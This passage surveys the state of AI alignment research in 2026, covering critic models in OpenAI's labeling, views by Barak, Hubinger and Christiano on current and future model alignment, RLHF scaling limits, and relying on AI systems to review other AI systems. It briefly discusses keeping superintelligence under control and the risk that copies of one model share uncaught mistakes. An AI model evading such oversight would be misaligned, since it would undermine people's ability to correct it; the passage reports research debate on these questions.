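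The clearest sign of assisted judgment in practice at OpenAI is its 2024 announcement that it was starting to add critics to its labeling process. The announcement shows what OpenAI intended at the time, but not how much it relies on critics in 2026. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that more capable models were better aligned, including in how well they followed their written specifications. He thought the improvement was too small for the higher stakes. He also listed resistance to deliberate attacks as unsolved, a problem that Casper and colleagues had considered tractable in 2023.

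Evan Hubinger of Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He found most current models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones.

The broader research approach has lasted better than the specific plans for debate and decomposition. In a 2016 post, Christiano urged researchers to study how to align AI built with existing kinds of techniques, which he called "prosaic" AI. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) describes this as more or less the standard way of thinking in AI safety.

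Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, told BetaKit and other media in October 2026 that RLHF is "extremely difficult to scale" and "will probably break down at some point." In a November interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he said that better graders, the systems that score a model's work during training, would help for the next few generations of models. He did not give any single current approach a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

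Both Leike and Christiano hope that AI systems will do much of the remaining research. Leike expects people to be able to check a human-level AI researcher's work, since alignment research is their own field. A reader of his post objected that copies of one model would tend to make the same subtle mistakes, with no independent researchers to catch them. Christiano predicts that large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard to follow, so people will have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems.
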